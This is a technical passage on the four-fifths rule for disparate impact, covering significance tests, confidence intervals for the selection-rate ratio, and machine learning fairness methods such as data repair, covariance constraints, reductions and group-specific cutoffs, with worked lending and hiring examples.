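A significance test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the true rates were equal. By convention, a gap is significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. The four-fifths rule depends only on the size of the ratio, so a ratio can fall below four-fifths without the gap being significant, and a gap can be significant even when the ratio is above four-fifths.

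| People selected | Ratio | 95% interval | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.66 | Yes | No |
| 19 of 500 and 1 of 150 | 0.18 | 0.02 to 1.30 | Yes | Depends on the test |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 | No | Yes |

The first and third rows represent the small and national employers for which the 1978 Guidelines made exceptions. In the third row, the gap between the rates is about seven standard errors, so the data rule out equal rates. They are also strong evidence that the system meets the four-fifths rule, because the interval for the ratio lies entirely above 0.8.

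The middle row comes from Spradlin and Drane (1978), *Additional Comments on the Application of Statistical Analysis to Differential Pass-Fail Rates*. White test-takers passed at more than five times the rate of Black test-takers, yet the usual test of the difference between two rates gave a z statistic of 1.95, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. A likelihood ratio test, which is equally acceptable, gave 5.08 against a critical value of 3.84 and rejected equal rates. Spradlin and Drane suggest that nobody should infer adverse impact when two acceptable tests conflict. That seems too strict, because a z of 1.95 is almost the same evidence as a z of 1.96, and the disagreement mostly reflects how poorly these approximations work when only one person in a group has passed. The lender's figures produce a similar conflict, as the z test rejects equal rates (z = 2.09) but the confidence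 interval just reaches parity.

Elaine Shoben, a law professor, argued in 1978 for replacing the four-fifths rule with a significance test, because the rule ignores sample size. But a very large employer will fail a significance test over a trivial gap, and a small one can pass with a large gap. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several test statistics and found that significance testing is of limited value in small samples because of its low *power*, the chance of detecting a gap that exists. If the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, a standard test with 100 people per group detects the gap only about 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 390 people per group.

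An employer that reports "no significant difference" after 60 hiring decisions has shown very little. Cascio and Aguinis warn against reading such a result as evidence that the rates are equal, or a more significant result as evidence of a larger gap.

Requiring both a significant difference and a low ratio, as California did in 1972, reduces false alarms but adds misses, because the data must meet both conditions before anyone infers a problem. Which error is worse depends on what a low ratio leads to. False alarms do little harm if a low ratio only prompts an official to look more closely, but they do more harm if it leads directly to a change in who gets hired.

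### Reporting an interval

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues observe in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning through the prism of Statistical Parity* (2020) that most machine learning work using the ratio as a fairness measure gives it without a margin of error. The same group had already derived a confidence interval for it in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018). Their method, the *delta method*, treats the ratio as a linear function of the counts near its true value, so that its variation can be calculated from the known variation in the counts. In 2020 they checked the method on a census dataset widely used to test fairness methods, in which the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They resampled the data 1,000 times and recomputed the ratio each time. The formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and the resampling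 gave 0.349 to 0.385.

On that dataset, with tens of thousands of records, the interval hardly matters because the ratio between women and men is far below 0.8. It matters much more for German Credit, a much smaller dataset of bank lending decisions. Besse and colleagues compared applicants by origin and found a ratio of 0.77, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. They concluded that the data could not show discrimination by the bank, because the ratio was not significantly lower than 0.8.

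The data could not show that the bank met the threshold either. The formal test in the same paper assumes that the ratio is at or below the threshold unless there is evidence that it is higher, and an observed ratio of 0.77 cannot provide that evidence. The choice of starting assumption decides which side a small sample puts at a disadvantage. Someone accusing the bank should have to show that the ratio is below 0.8, but if the bank wants to advertise its system as compliant, it seems fair to ask it to show that the ratio is above 0.8.

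Analysts also have to choose how to build the interval. The delta method works directly on the ratio and gives an interval symmetric around it, while the log method gives an asymmetric one. For true rates of 0.5 and 0.4 with 100 people per group, the delta method gives 0.55 to 1.05 and the log method gives 0.59 to 1.09. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* compares the two on household income data for all 50 US states and recommends the delta method except in samples of about 50 or fewer, where it behaves erratically. With larger samples the choice rarely changes a conclusion. In 1,500 comparisons, the log method conflicted with a test of the difference between the two rates 21 times, mostly in samples of fewer than 30.

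The same review describes how the Labor Department's office for federal contractors considered both chance and the size of the gap in its 2020 rules. The office first checked whether the gap between selection rates was at least twice its standard error. If it was, the office was likely to act when the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.8, and very likely to act when it was below 0.7. According to the review, these steps never test whether the true ratio is below 0.8, so an employer with an observed ratio of 0.75 could still attribute the shortfall below 0.8 to chance.

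An interval around the ratio addresses that objection, and both the review and Besse and colleagues recommend one. A useful report would also give the number of people selected and considered in each group, so that readers can check the interval. It would include the number of groups compared too, because an ordinary interval does not account for choosing the two most extreme groups.

### Systems tuned to exactly 0.8

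A system adjusted until it just meets the threshold can fall below it on new data because of sampling error. Besse and colleagues made this kind of adjustment in their 2020 experiments, choosing a cutoff for women that brought the ratio close to 0.8 on the training data and then using it for further predictions. If a system's true ratio is 0.8, about half of new samples of the same kind of data will have a ratio below that. In practice the developer knows only the training ratio, and the true ratio may be a little higher or lower. Without a reason to expect one more than the other, the chance of falling short is still about half.

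A program that searches for the most accurate or profitable system with a training ratio of at least 0.8 may tend to favour candidates whose training ratio is high partly by chance. Their ratios on new data would then be lower on average than in training.

When the true ratio is exactly 0.8, collecting more data makes shortfalls smaller but no less frequent. With true rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and 1,000 people per group, about one new sample in ten has a ratio below 0.75. With 10,000 per group almost none do, but about half are still below 0.8. To pass 95% of the time with 1,000 people per group and an unprotected rate of 50%, a system needs a true ratio of about 0.87. Because the training ratio is itself an estimate, a developer with a training sample of the same size needs a training ratio of about 0.89. With 100 people per group, no margin is enough to pass that reliably, since even a system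 with equal true rates fails about one time in nine.

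## Enforcing a threshold through the data or the training

A developer who wants a system's p-rule to reach τ can change the data it learns from, change the training, or adjust the cutoffs afterwards. Researchers developed the main methods for the first two between 2014 and 2020, and tested them on small models and public datasets of at most about 60,000 people. A current system might lose more or less accuracy than they reported, but the mathematical difficulties are the same today.

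### Why the ratio is hard to train on

Most of these systems score each person on features such as income and payment history, and select everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Training adjusts the weights on the features in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the *loss*. This works only if a small change in the weights produces a small change in the loss.

Selection rates change in jumps. For the lender that approved 60 of 100 unprotected applicants and 21 of 50 protected ones, a small change in the weights that moves nobody across the cutoff leaves both rates unchanged, so the training program gets no information about which direction would help. When one protected applicant crosses the cutoff, the protected group's rate jumps by two percentage points.

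The other difficulty is that the problem is not *convex*. In a convex problem, the average of two acceptable solutions is always acceptable and the loss is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the best solution. Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants have a steady job and whether they have savings. Half the unprotected group has both and the other half has neither. Half the protected group has only a job and the other half has only savings. A rule that requires a job approves 50% of each group, as does a rule that requires savings, so both rules have a p-rule of 1. If the lender averages the two rules, giving each feature half the weight and keeping the same cutoff, only people with both a job and savings pass. That is 50% of the unprotected group and nobody from the protected group, so the p-rule is 0.

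Zafar and colleagues gave both difficulties as their reason for not training on selection rates directly.

### Writing the condition without a division

Part of the trouble comes from the division, and simple algebra removes it. If the protected group is the one at risk, the condition q_protected / q_unprotected ≥ τ is equivalent to

q_protected − τ·q_unprotected ≥ 0

as long as the system selects at least one unprotected person. For the lender with τ = 0.8, the left side is 0.42 − 0.8 × 0.60 = −0.06. The protected group's rate is six percentage points too low, which for 50 people means three approvals.

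A ratio of two rates is neither convex nor concave, so when two systems' rates are averaged, the resulting ratio can be higher or lower than the average of their ratios. For example, two systems with ratios of 0.5 and 1 have an average ratio of 0.75. If their rates are 10% and 20% in one system and 40% and 40% in the other, the averaged rates are 25% and 30%, a ratio of 0.83. If the rates are 20% and 40% in one and 20% and 20% in the other, the averaged rates are 20% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67. The left side of the rewritten condition is linear in the rates, so its value at the averaged rates is the average of its values for the two systems. Each protected approval adds 1/50, or 0.02, to the left side, and each unprotected approval subtracts 0.8/100, or 0.008.

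The condition protects only one group, so to enforce the symmetric p-rule, a developer adds the same condition with the groups swapped. Four groups require twelve conditions, one for each ordered pair.

A system that selects nobody satisfies the linear form, because both rates are zero, so the loss has to penalise that outcome. Training programs also usually allow a small violation of the constraint, which can lower the ratio considerably when selection rates are low. If the program allows a shortfall of 0.01, the ratio can fall to τ − 0.01/q_unprotected. For τ = 0.8, that is 0.78 when the unprotected rate is 50% and 0.60 when it is 5%.

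*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) calls the ratio condition the τ-rule and enforces it by solving a series of problems with linear constraints. For example, if every group's selection rate lies between 20% and 25%, the lowest rate is at least 0.8 times the highest. A program can try many such ranges and keep the most accurate result.

Rewriting the condition does not remove the jumps, because the rates still change only when someone crosses the cutoff. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid these jumps.

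### Changing the data

Feldman and colleagues worked on the features rather than the training. They wanted a check that an outsider could run without access to the decision system, which a company may keep secret. They reasoned that if nobody can work out an applicant's group from the other features, no system that uses only those features can select the groups at very different rates. They therefore test the data by training a program to predict the group from those features and measuring how often it is wrong.

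They measure this with the *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 50% for random guessing. Any selection rule can serve as a guess about group membership, by guessing "unprotected" for everyone it selects and "protected" for everyone else. The guess is wrong for the protected people it selects and for the unprotected people it rejects, so

balanced error rate = (1 + q_protected − q_unprotected) / 2

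When the ratio is exactly 0.8, q_unprotected is 1.25 × q_protected, and the formula becomes 1/2 − q_protected/8. For the lender's protected rate of 0.42, this is 0.4475. Any rule with that protected rate and a ratio below 0.8 has a balanced error rate below 0.4475, so no such rule can exist if the best predictor of group membership has a balanced error rate above that. The lender's own decisions predict the group with a balanced error rate of 0.41, which is below 0.4475, so its data fail this test.

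The certificate covers only rules that select the protected group at a rate at least as high as in the existing data. Feldman and colleagues take that rate from the data, but a later system may be stricter. Suppose the best predictor has a balanced error rate of 0.46, which is above 0.4475, so the data pass. A rule that approves 5% of protected and 13% of unprotected applicants also has a balanced error rate of 0.46, but its ratio of selection rates is 0.38. The certificate also depends on a good predictor, since a weak one may miss a pattern that the decision system will find.

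The test worked within those limits. Feldman and colleagues applied three kinds of classifier to original and altered versions of three datasets. When the data passed the test, the classifiers' decisions rarely had a ratio below 0.8, and the few exceptions were very close to 0.8.

If the data fail, Feldman and colleagues *repair* each feature. They find each person's rank within their group and replace the value with the one at that rank in a distribution midway between the groups. In their invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The order within each group stays the same, and the repaired score no longer gives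 any information about sex.

A developer can also repair the data partially, by moving each value only some of the way. With a halfway repair, the man would have 562.5 and the woman 687.5. This lets the developer aim for a ratio of 0.8 instead of 1, but they have to find the right amount of repair by trial.

The loss of utility varied greatly between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured utility as 1 minus the balanced error rate of the final predictions. On the Adult census income dataset, full repair for sex reduced utility from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, where the groups were people under and over 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, the score for random guessing. They suspected that the decisions recorded in the data explained the difference. The drop in utility is hard to interpret if the original decisions were biased, because a fairer system would then disagree with them.

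On the Adult dataset, repairing for race and sex together reduced utility about as much as the worse of the two separate repairs. Feldman and colleagues thought the dataset's size helped, since each combination of race and sex still had many members.

The repair has a legal problem because it changes a person's score based on their group. In the invented example, a man who scored 500 would receive 625, while a woman with the same score would receive about 438. This looks like disparate treatment, and Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that their approach resembles selection practices that courts had examined.

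Repair also has a mathematical gap, because the proof that it hides group membership covers a single feature, while Feldman and colleagues repair several features one at a time. In the example of the job and the savings, each feature is equally common in both groups, so the repair would change nothing. A system trained on those data could still learn to require both features, and it would then reject the whole protected group.

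### Limiting the gap between average scores

Zafar and colleagues left the data unchanged and added a constraint to the training. They replaced the selection rates with a quantity that changes smoothly, the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary. In a linear model, a person's distance d is their score minus the cutoff, so it is positive for people the system selects and negative for people it rejects. The covariance is the average of (z − z̄)·d over everyone in the data, where z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and z̄ is the average of z.

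For two groups, the covariance equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between the groups' average distances, so limiting it limits that difference. The average distance depends smoothly on the weights, and in these models the constraint is convex. The training program minimises the usual loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c, where the developer chooses c. Training requires data on people's groups, but making decisions does not, which avoids the legal problem with repaired scores.

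The limit c does not correspond to any particular p-rule. Zafar and colleagues observed that the p-rule rose as c fell, and was about 1 when the covariance was zero, but they could not derive the relationship. A developer who wants a p-rule of at least 0.8 has to train models with successively smaller values of c, measure the p-rule of each, and choose one that passes.

In the longer 2019 version of the paper, Zafar and colleagues generated two artificial datasets of 4,000 people each. Group membership was more closely tied to the correct answer in one dataset than in the other. They trained a logistic regression, a standard linear model, on each dataset without a constraint, and then with a loose and a tight limit. The p-rules here follow from the selection rates they reported.

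| Link between group and correct answer | Constraint | Selection rates | p-rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 0.33 and 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Weaker | Loose | 0.44 and 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Weaker | Tight | 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Stronger | None | 0.21 and 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Stronger | Loose | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Stronger | Tight | 0.47 and 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

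In both datasets, each of the two answers was correct for half the people, so guessing would be right half the time. With the stronger link, bringing the model close to parity removed most of its advantage over guessing. With the weaker link, the last step, from 0.71 to 0.98, reduced accuracy more than the first, which is one reason a developer might stop at 0.8.

The losses on real data were much smaller. On Adult, the unconstrained logistic regression was 84.6% accurate and selected 8% of women and 26% of men, a p-rule of about 0.31. The ratio in the records was 0.36, so the model made the disparity slightly worse. Zafar and colleagues then trained a constrained version that could also use sex as a feature. It was 83.9% accurate, with a nine-percentage-point gap between the selection rates. Separate cutoffs set after training reduced the gap to one point, with 82.8% accuracy.

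A nine-point gap in selection rates is unlikely to satisfy the four-fifths rule here. At a ratio of 0.8, the gap is one-fifth of the higher rate, so the men's rate would have to be at least 45%, but the unconstrained model selected only 26% of men. The small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost at a ratio of 0.8.

The other real dataset, Bank, records whether 41,188 bank clients signed up for a term deposit. Zafar and colleagues treated clients aged 25 to 60 as the protected group, although they made up 95% of the data. The unconstrained model was right 91.1% of the time and selected 6% of the protected group and 25% of everyone else, giving a p-rule of 0.24. The constrained model that could use age group as a feature was right 90.8% of the time, with a gap of one percentage point between the groups.

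That loss is larger than it looks, because a model that selected nobody would be right 88.7% of the time, the share of clients who did not sign up. The constraint removed about an eighth of the original model's advantage over that baseline.

On Adult, the constraint moved some women into the selected group and some men out. On Bank, it only moved younger and older clients out, so the ratio improved without any gain for the protected group. Zafar and colleagues pointed out that a bank might not want to lose likely customers.

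They offered a second version of the method for this reason. It minimises the covariance while allowing the loss to rise by at most a set percentage, which can be zero. By this measure, the result is the least disparate model that performs about as well as the original. It resembles the alternative practice that a worker may propose at the last step of a disparate-impact case. A stricter variant also prevents the model from rejecting any unprotected person whom the original model selected. It raised the p-rule by selecting more people from both groups, but was less accurate at the same p-rule.

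### When the covariance is zero but the ratio is low

Two groups can have the same average score and very different selection rates. Suppose half of the unprotected group scores one point above the cutoff and half scores one point below. Their average score is at the cutoff and their selection rate is 50%. In the protected group, one person in ten scores nine points above the cutoff and the rest score one point below. Their average is also at the cutoff, so the covariance between group and score is zero, but their selection rate is 10% and the p-rule is 0.2.

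Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined several such proxies and found that models could satisfy them and still be very unfair. The covariance does not depend on where the cutoff is, because raising the cutoff lowers everyone's distance by the same amount and leaves the gap between the averages unchanged. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but the unprotected group's scores are twice as spread out. With the cutoff at the average, half of each group passes and the p-rule is 1. If the cutoff rises by one standard deviation of the protected group's scores, 16% of the protected group and 31% of the unprotected group pass, and the p-rule falls to 0.51. The covariance is zero in both cases.

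Flexible models make the problem worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained models with curved decision boundaries on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, varying the limit on the covariance and the strength of a standard penalty on complexity. When the penalty was weak and the models were complex, changing the fairness limit had almost no effect on the gap between selection rates. A complex model can greatly change the scores of a few people, which brings the groups' average scores together while nearly everyone keeps the same decision. The constraint worked better on simpler models, which cannot adjust individual scores so freely.

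In a milder case from their 2019 experiments, Zafar and colleagues trained a model with curved boundaries on artificial data with a covariance limit of zero. It selected 45% of one group and 37% of the other, so the p-rule was 0.82, just above the four-fifths threshold, although the constraint was as tight as possible. Accuracy fell from 94% to 56%.

Lohaus and colleagues also tested a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues that bounds the true gap between selection rates from above and below. On their example dataset, the method had no solution if the permitted gap in each direction was 1.13 or less. Two selection rates can never differ by more than 1, so any limit the method could meet did not restrict the gap.

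One response is to use a closer proxy. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) replaces each yes-or-no decision with tanh(c·max(0, d)), where c is a constant. This is 0 for people the system rejects and rises towards 1 for people it selects, so one very high score cannot count for more than one selection. In the example of the two groups with equal averages, c = 1 gives approximate selection rates of 0.38 and 0.10. Their ratio is 0.26, close to the true 0.2. However, the function is flat below the cutoff, so a protected person who narrowly misses it gives the training no signal.

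Lohaus and colleagues instead searched for the right weight on an imperfect proxy. They add the signed proxy to the loss, so that a low weight favours one group and a high weight favours the other. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap between selection rates changes continuously with this weight. Some weight between the extremes therefore makes the gap zero, and a program can find it by measuring the actual rates as it adjusts the weight. The same reasoning should work for a threshold, since a ratio that moves continuously from below 0.8 to above it must equal 0.8 at some weight.

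A weak proxy does little harm if the developer measures the p-rule of the final decisions, which takes only a few lines of code. Developers can mislead readers if they report that a model satisfied a fairness constraint without saying that the constraint applied to average scores.

### Constraints on the rates themselves

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, put constraints on the selection rates and used no proxy for them. Their method handles any condition that is linear in the rates, so the rewritten ratio condition fits. It works by turning the constraint into a price. The price, a *Lagrange multiplier* written λ, multiplies the violation, and the program adds the result to the error rate:

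error rate + λ·(τ·q_unprotected − q_protected)

The rates are averages over people, so the program can divide this penalty among individual decisions. Suppose each mistake has a penalty of 1. With the lender's 100 unprotected and 50 protected applicants and τ = 0.8, approving an unprotected applicant adds 1.2λ to the total penalty, and approving a protected one subtracts 3λ. Ordinary training software can usually handle different penalties for different people, so the developer can keep using the same kind of model.

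With λ = 0.1, approving an unprotected applicant adds 0.12 to the loss and approving a protected one subtracts 0.30. If the model can use group membership, the loss is lowest when it approves unprotected applicants whose chance of repaying is above 56% and protected applicants whose chance is above 35%. With λ = 0, the threshold would be 50% for everyone. If the model cannot use group membership, it has to approximate the two separate thresholds through features that correlate with the group.

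The program begins with equal prices on all the constraints and repeats the following steps:

1. It trains a model with the current costs.
2. It measures the selection rates and computes how far each constraint is from being met.
3. It raises λ if the model violates the constraint and lowers it if the model has room to spare.
4. It averages all the models so far, and stops when neither a different model nor a different λ would improve the result by more than a small amount.

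Step 4 averages the models' decisions, not their weights. For each applicant, the system picks one of the trained models at random and uses its decision, which solves the convexity problem. In the job and savings example, averaging the weights of the two rules rejected the whole protected group, but picking one of the rules at random for each applicant approves 50% of both groups. Random choice also lets a developer meet a threshold exactly. If one model approves 60% of one group and 42% of the other, and a second model approves 58% and 54%, their ratios are 0.70 and 0.93. Using the second model for about 44% of applicants gives a ratio of 0.80.

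The drawback of this flexibility is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions because of a random draw, which would be hard to explain to the rejected one. An alternative from Agarwal and colleagues is to train one model for each of many values of λ and keep the best. The resulting model makes no random choices, but the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of groups. In their tests, its results on new data closely matched those of the random mixture.

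Their method has a guarantee that the proxies lack. If the software finds the best model for each set of costs, the final mixture is nearly as accurate as the best mixture that satisfies the constraints, and it nearly satisfies them on new data. For most kinds of model, the remaining violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many people from that group. In practice, software only approximates the best model, which weakens the guarantee.

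Agarwal and colleagues loosen the constraint slightly during training to allow for sampling error, so that they do not exclude a model that is fair in the population but looks slightly unfair in the sample. A developer who has to pass an audit needs a tighter constraint instead, with a training ratio some way above 0.8.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including Adult, with logistic regression and with decision trees. They compared it with adjusting scores after training and with two ways of changing the training data. It nearly always matched or beat the alternatives, and almost all the methods reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy. The largest relative rise in errors was on a Dutch census dataset used to predict who had a prestigious occupation.

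These experiments measured demographic parity by the largest difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate, so they do not directly show how much accuracy is lost in reaching a p-rule of 0.8. If every group is within ε of an overall rate r, the p-rule is at least (r − ε)/(r + ε), which is 0.8 when ε is one-ninth of r. The largest difference that guarantees a p-rule of 0.8 is therefore about 2.8 percentage points when the overall rate is 25%, and about half a point when it is 5%. Agarwal and colleagues tried allowances from 0.001 to 0.1, and the largest would permit ratios far below four-fifths on most hiring or lending data.

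Fairlearn, which grew out of this work, also lets a developer set the constraint as a ratio, but it compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate rather than the highest group's rate. A bound of 0.8 requires each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the overall rate. If the lender approved 22 of its 50 protected applicants and 60 of its 100 unprotected ones, the overall rate would be 54.7% and the protected group's rate 44%. The ratio of 0.805 satisfies the bound, but the p-rule is 0.44 / 0.60 = 0.73.

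In the worst case, one group is at 0.8 times the overall rate and another at 1.25 times, so the p-rule is 0.64. To guarantee a p-rule of 0.8 for any group sizes, the developer has to set the bound to the square root of 0.8, or about 0.894.

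## Enforcing a threshold with group-specific cutoffs

A developer can also change the cutoffs that turn scores into decisions, without changing the data or the training. If the protected group's selection rate is too low, the developer can lower that group's cutoff, raise the other group's, or both. When the scores are accurate, no other method achieves more utility at the same p-rule. But US law prohibits employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests, so employers, who are most concerned with the four-fifths rule, often cannot use this method to meet it.

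### Why one cutoff per group is best

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying, and its gain from an approval is that chance minus 0.5. Without a fairness constraint, it approves everyone whose chance is above 50%. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove that under a p-rule constraint the best rule uses a separate cutoff for each group.

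The best lending rule under a p-rule threshold sets a cutoff for each group, because the p-rule depends only on the share of each group that the lender approves. Suppose the best rule approves 40% of the protected group. Approving any other 40% would give the same p-rule, so the lender should choose the 40% most likely to repay, which means setting a cutoff for that group. The same reasoning applies to the other group and to any pair of approval rates.

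The proof assumes that people rarely have exactly the same score. If 50 protected applicants all have a 45% chance of repaying and the lender needs to approve 20 of them, a cutoff would approve all of them or none. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that, in a broader setting, the best rule still has one cutoff per group but may need to choose at random among people exactly at the cutoff.

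### A worked example

Two groups of equal size apply to the lender. Group A is unprotected, and its members' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Group B is protected, and its members' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75. Utility here is the average gain per applicant in group A plus the average gain per applicant in group B.

With a single cutoff of 0.5, the lender approves 50% of group A and 33.3% of group B, which gives a p-rule of 0.667. Approved members of group A have chances between 0.5 and 1, so the average gain from each is 0.25. Those in group B have chances between 0.5 and 0.75, so the average gain is 0.125. Utility is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.333 × 0.125 = 0.1667.

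To find the best rule for a threshold τ, write a and b for the two groups' selection rates. If the lender approves the top share a of group A, its cutoff is 1 − a and its average gain per approval is 0.5 − a/2. For group B, the cutoff is 0.75(1 − b) and the average gain is 0.25 − 0.375b. So

utility = 0.5a − 0.5a² + 0.25b − 0.375b²

Setting b = τa leaves a formula in a alone, which is largest when

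a = (0.5 + 0.25τ) / (1 + 0.75τ²)

For τ = 0.8, this is 0.7 / 1.48 = 0.473, so b is 0.378.

| Required p-rule | Cutoffs (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | Utility | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual: 0.667) | 0.500, 0.500 | 50.0%, 33.3% | 0.1667 | – |
| 0.8 | 0.527, 0.466 | 47.3%, 37.8% | 0.1655 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.549, 0.446 | 45.1%, 40.6% | 0.1635 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.571, 0.429 | 42.9%, 42.9% | 0.1607 | 3.6% |

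The multiplier λ from the previous section gives the same cutoffs. With groups of equal size, they are 0.5 + τλ and 0.5 − λ. For τ = 0.8, λ is about 0.034, which moves the cutoffs to 0.527 and 0.466.

Reaching a p-rule of 0.8 lowers the lender's total gain only slightly because the applicants whose decisions change have chances close to 50%. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender turns down 27 members of group A whose chances are between 50% and 52.7%, and approves 45 more members of group B whose chances are between 46.6% and 50%. It gives up an average gain of 0.014 per applicant on the 27 and takes an average loss of 0.017 per applicant on the 45. To go beyond 0.8, it has to turn down better applicants and approve worse ones, so the total gain falls faster. Raising the p-rule from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the total gain by 1.05, from 0.8 to 0.9 by 2.05, and from 0.9 to 1 by 2.78.

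When the unconstrained p-rule is below 0.8, the best rule that meets the constraint has a p-rule of exactly 0.8. A lender at 0.9 is turning down members of group A who would be profitable and approving members of group B at a loss. It can gain by reversing some of those decisions until the p-rule falls to 0.8. A lender that maximises utility under a four-fifths constraint therefore aims for exactly 0.8 and will fall short of it in about half of new samples.

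These losses are real only if the scores are accurate. Suppose the lender's records are biased, and its scores for group B are only three-quarters of the true chances, so that both groups' true chances run evenly from 0 to 1. The lender would see the same scores and choose the same cutoffs, but its true utility would be 0.236 with a single cutoff, 0.242 at a p-rule of 0.8 and 0.245 at 1. Requiring a p-rule of 1, which appeared to lower utility by 3.6%, would actually raise it by 3.7%.

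### The trade-off curve

Plotting the lowest possible loss of utility against the required p-rule gives a trade-off curve. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, call it the *fairness frontier* and define it over all decision rules, so it doesn't depend on any particular method. The curve is zero up to the p-rule that the unconstrained system already has, 0.667 in the example. It never falls after that, because every rule that meets a stricter requirement also meets a looser one.

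They also prove that when fairness is measured as a weighted average of two error rates in guessing a person's group, the curve is convex, meaning that each equal step causes at least as large a loss as the one before. They caution that the proof does not cover the ratio. Costs rise in the example anyway, but a small change to it breaks the pattern. If group B's chances ran from 0 to only 0.4, every approval in that group would lose money. Raising the p-rule from 0.6 to 0.8 would then cost 0.0144, and raising it from 0.8 to 1 only 0.0131. The lender would increasingly meet the requirement by approving fewer members of group A, so each further step would take fewer extra approvals in group B.

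The curve rises higher when the features that predict repayment also strongly predict group membership. The less the two overlap, the more fairness a lender can achieve without loss. Menon and Williamson show that the loss at any point on the curve is the distance between an applicant's score and the break-even point, averaged over all applicants, with the distance set to zero for those whose decisions the constraint doesn't change.

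*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) extends these results by deriving the best cutoffs for three common measures of disparity at any permitted level. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider all possible decision rules and a wide range of fairness measures, including ones that focus on the worst-off group. They find that the best trade-offs always use group-specific cutoffs, for partial fairness as well as full equality. For some measures, the best rule selects people below an upper limit on the score, so it favours less qualified members of a group over more qualified ones. This does not happen under a p-rule constraint, because the best rule then always selects the highest scores in each group.

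Wilms and Heitz suggest using the curve as a benchmark in discrimination cases, which would help at the last step, when a worker proposes an alternative practice. The curve requires only an estimate of how the chances of success are distributed in each group, so it takes much less computation than a search through thousands of models. But most points on the curve are rules with different cutoffs for different groups. A worker who shows that an employer's system lies far from the curve has shown that a better rule exists, but the employer may not be allowed to use it.

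### When the system cannot use group membership

Developers often use group membership in training but not in making decisions, as Zafar and colleagues did. Lipton and colleagues prove that such a method can never be more accurate than group-specific cutoffs that give the two groups the same selection rates as the method does, and that it is equally accurate only when it makes the same decisions.

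Menon and Williamson give the best rule for this case. The cutoff now varies from person to person with g, the probability that someone with their features belongs to the unprotected group. For two groups of equal size and a break-even point of 0.5, their formula becomes

cutoff = 0.5 + λ(τ·g − (1 − g))

If g is 1 or 0, this gives the two group cutoffs. For values in between, the system estimates a person's group from their features and adjusts the cutoff according to that estimate.

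In the worked example, suppose the lender sees only each applicant's score. Below 0.75, group B's scores are more densely packed than group A's, so g is 3/7. Above 0.75, all applicants are in group A, so g is 1. A p-rule of 0.8 then requires a λ of 0.35, which gives a cutoff of 0.42 for scores up to 0.75 and 0.78 for scores above it. The lender approves people with a 42% chance of repaying and turns down people with a 77% chance, because only members of group A have scores that high. Utility falls to 0.151, a loss of about 9%, compared with a loss of 0.7% when the lender can use group membership.

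A lender unwilling to use group-specific cutoffs could instead lower a single cutoff for everyone. To reach a p-rule of 0.8, it would have to set the cutoff at 0.375, which approves 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B and loses 10.9% of utility. To reach a p-rule of 1, it would have to approve everybody and would lose money overall.

Lipton and colleagues showed the same effect with invented hiring data. They generated 2,000 applicants, half of them women. Men had an average of 11 years' experience and women had 5. Women also had longer hair, but past employers had hired on experience alone. An unconstrained model was 96% accurate, with a p-rule of 0.26. Zafar and colleagues' constraint made the hiring rates nearly equal, with the women's slightly higher, but accuracy fell to 74%. The constrained model did this by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with at least 12 years' experience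 because their hair was short, and hired men with less experience because theirs was long.

Their less contrived test used records of about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university, where men and women had almost equal admission rates. To simulate past bias, they changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They trained a model on half of the altered records and tested it on the other half. The features were weak predictors of sex. A model trained to predict sex from them ranked a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

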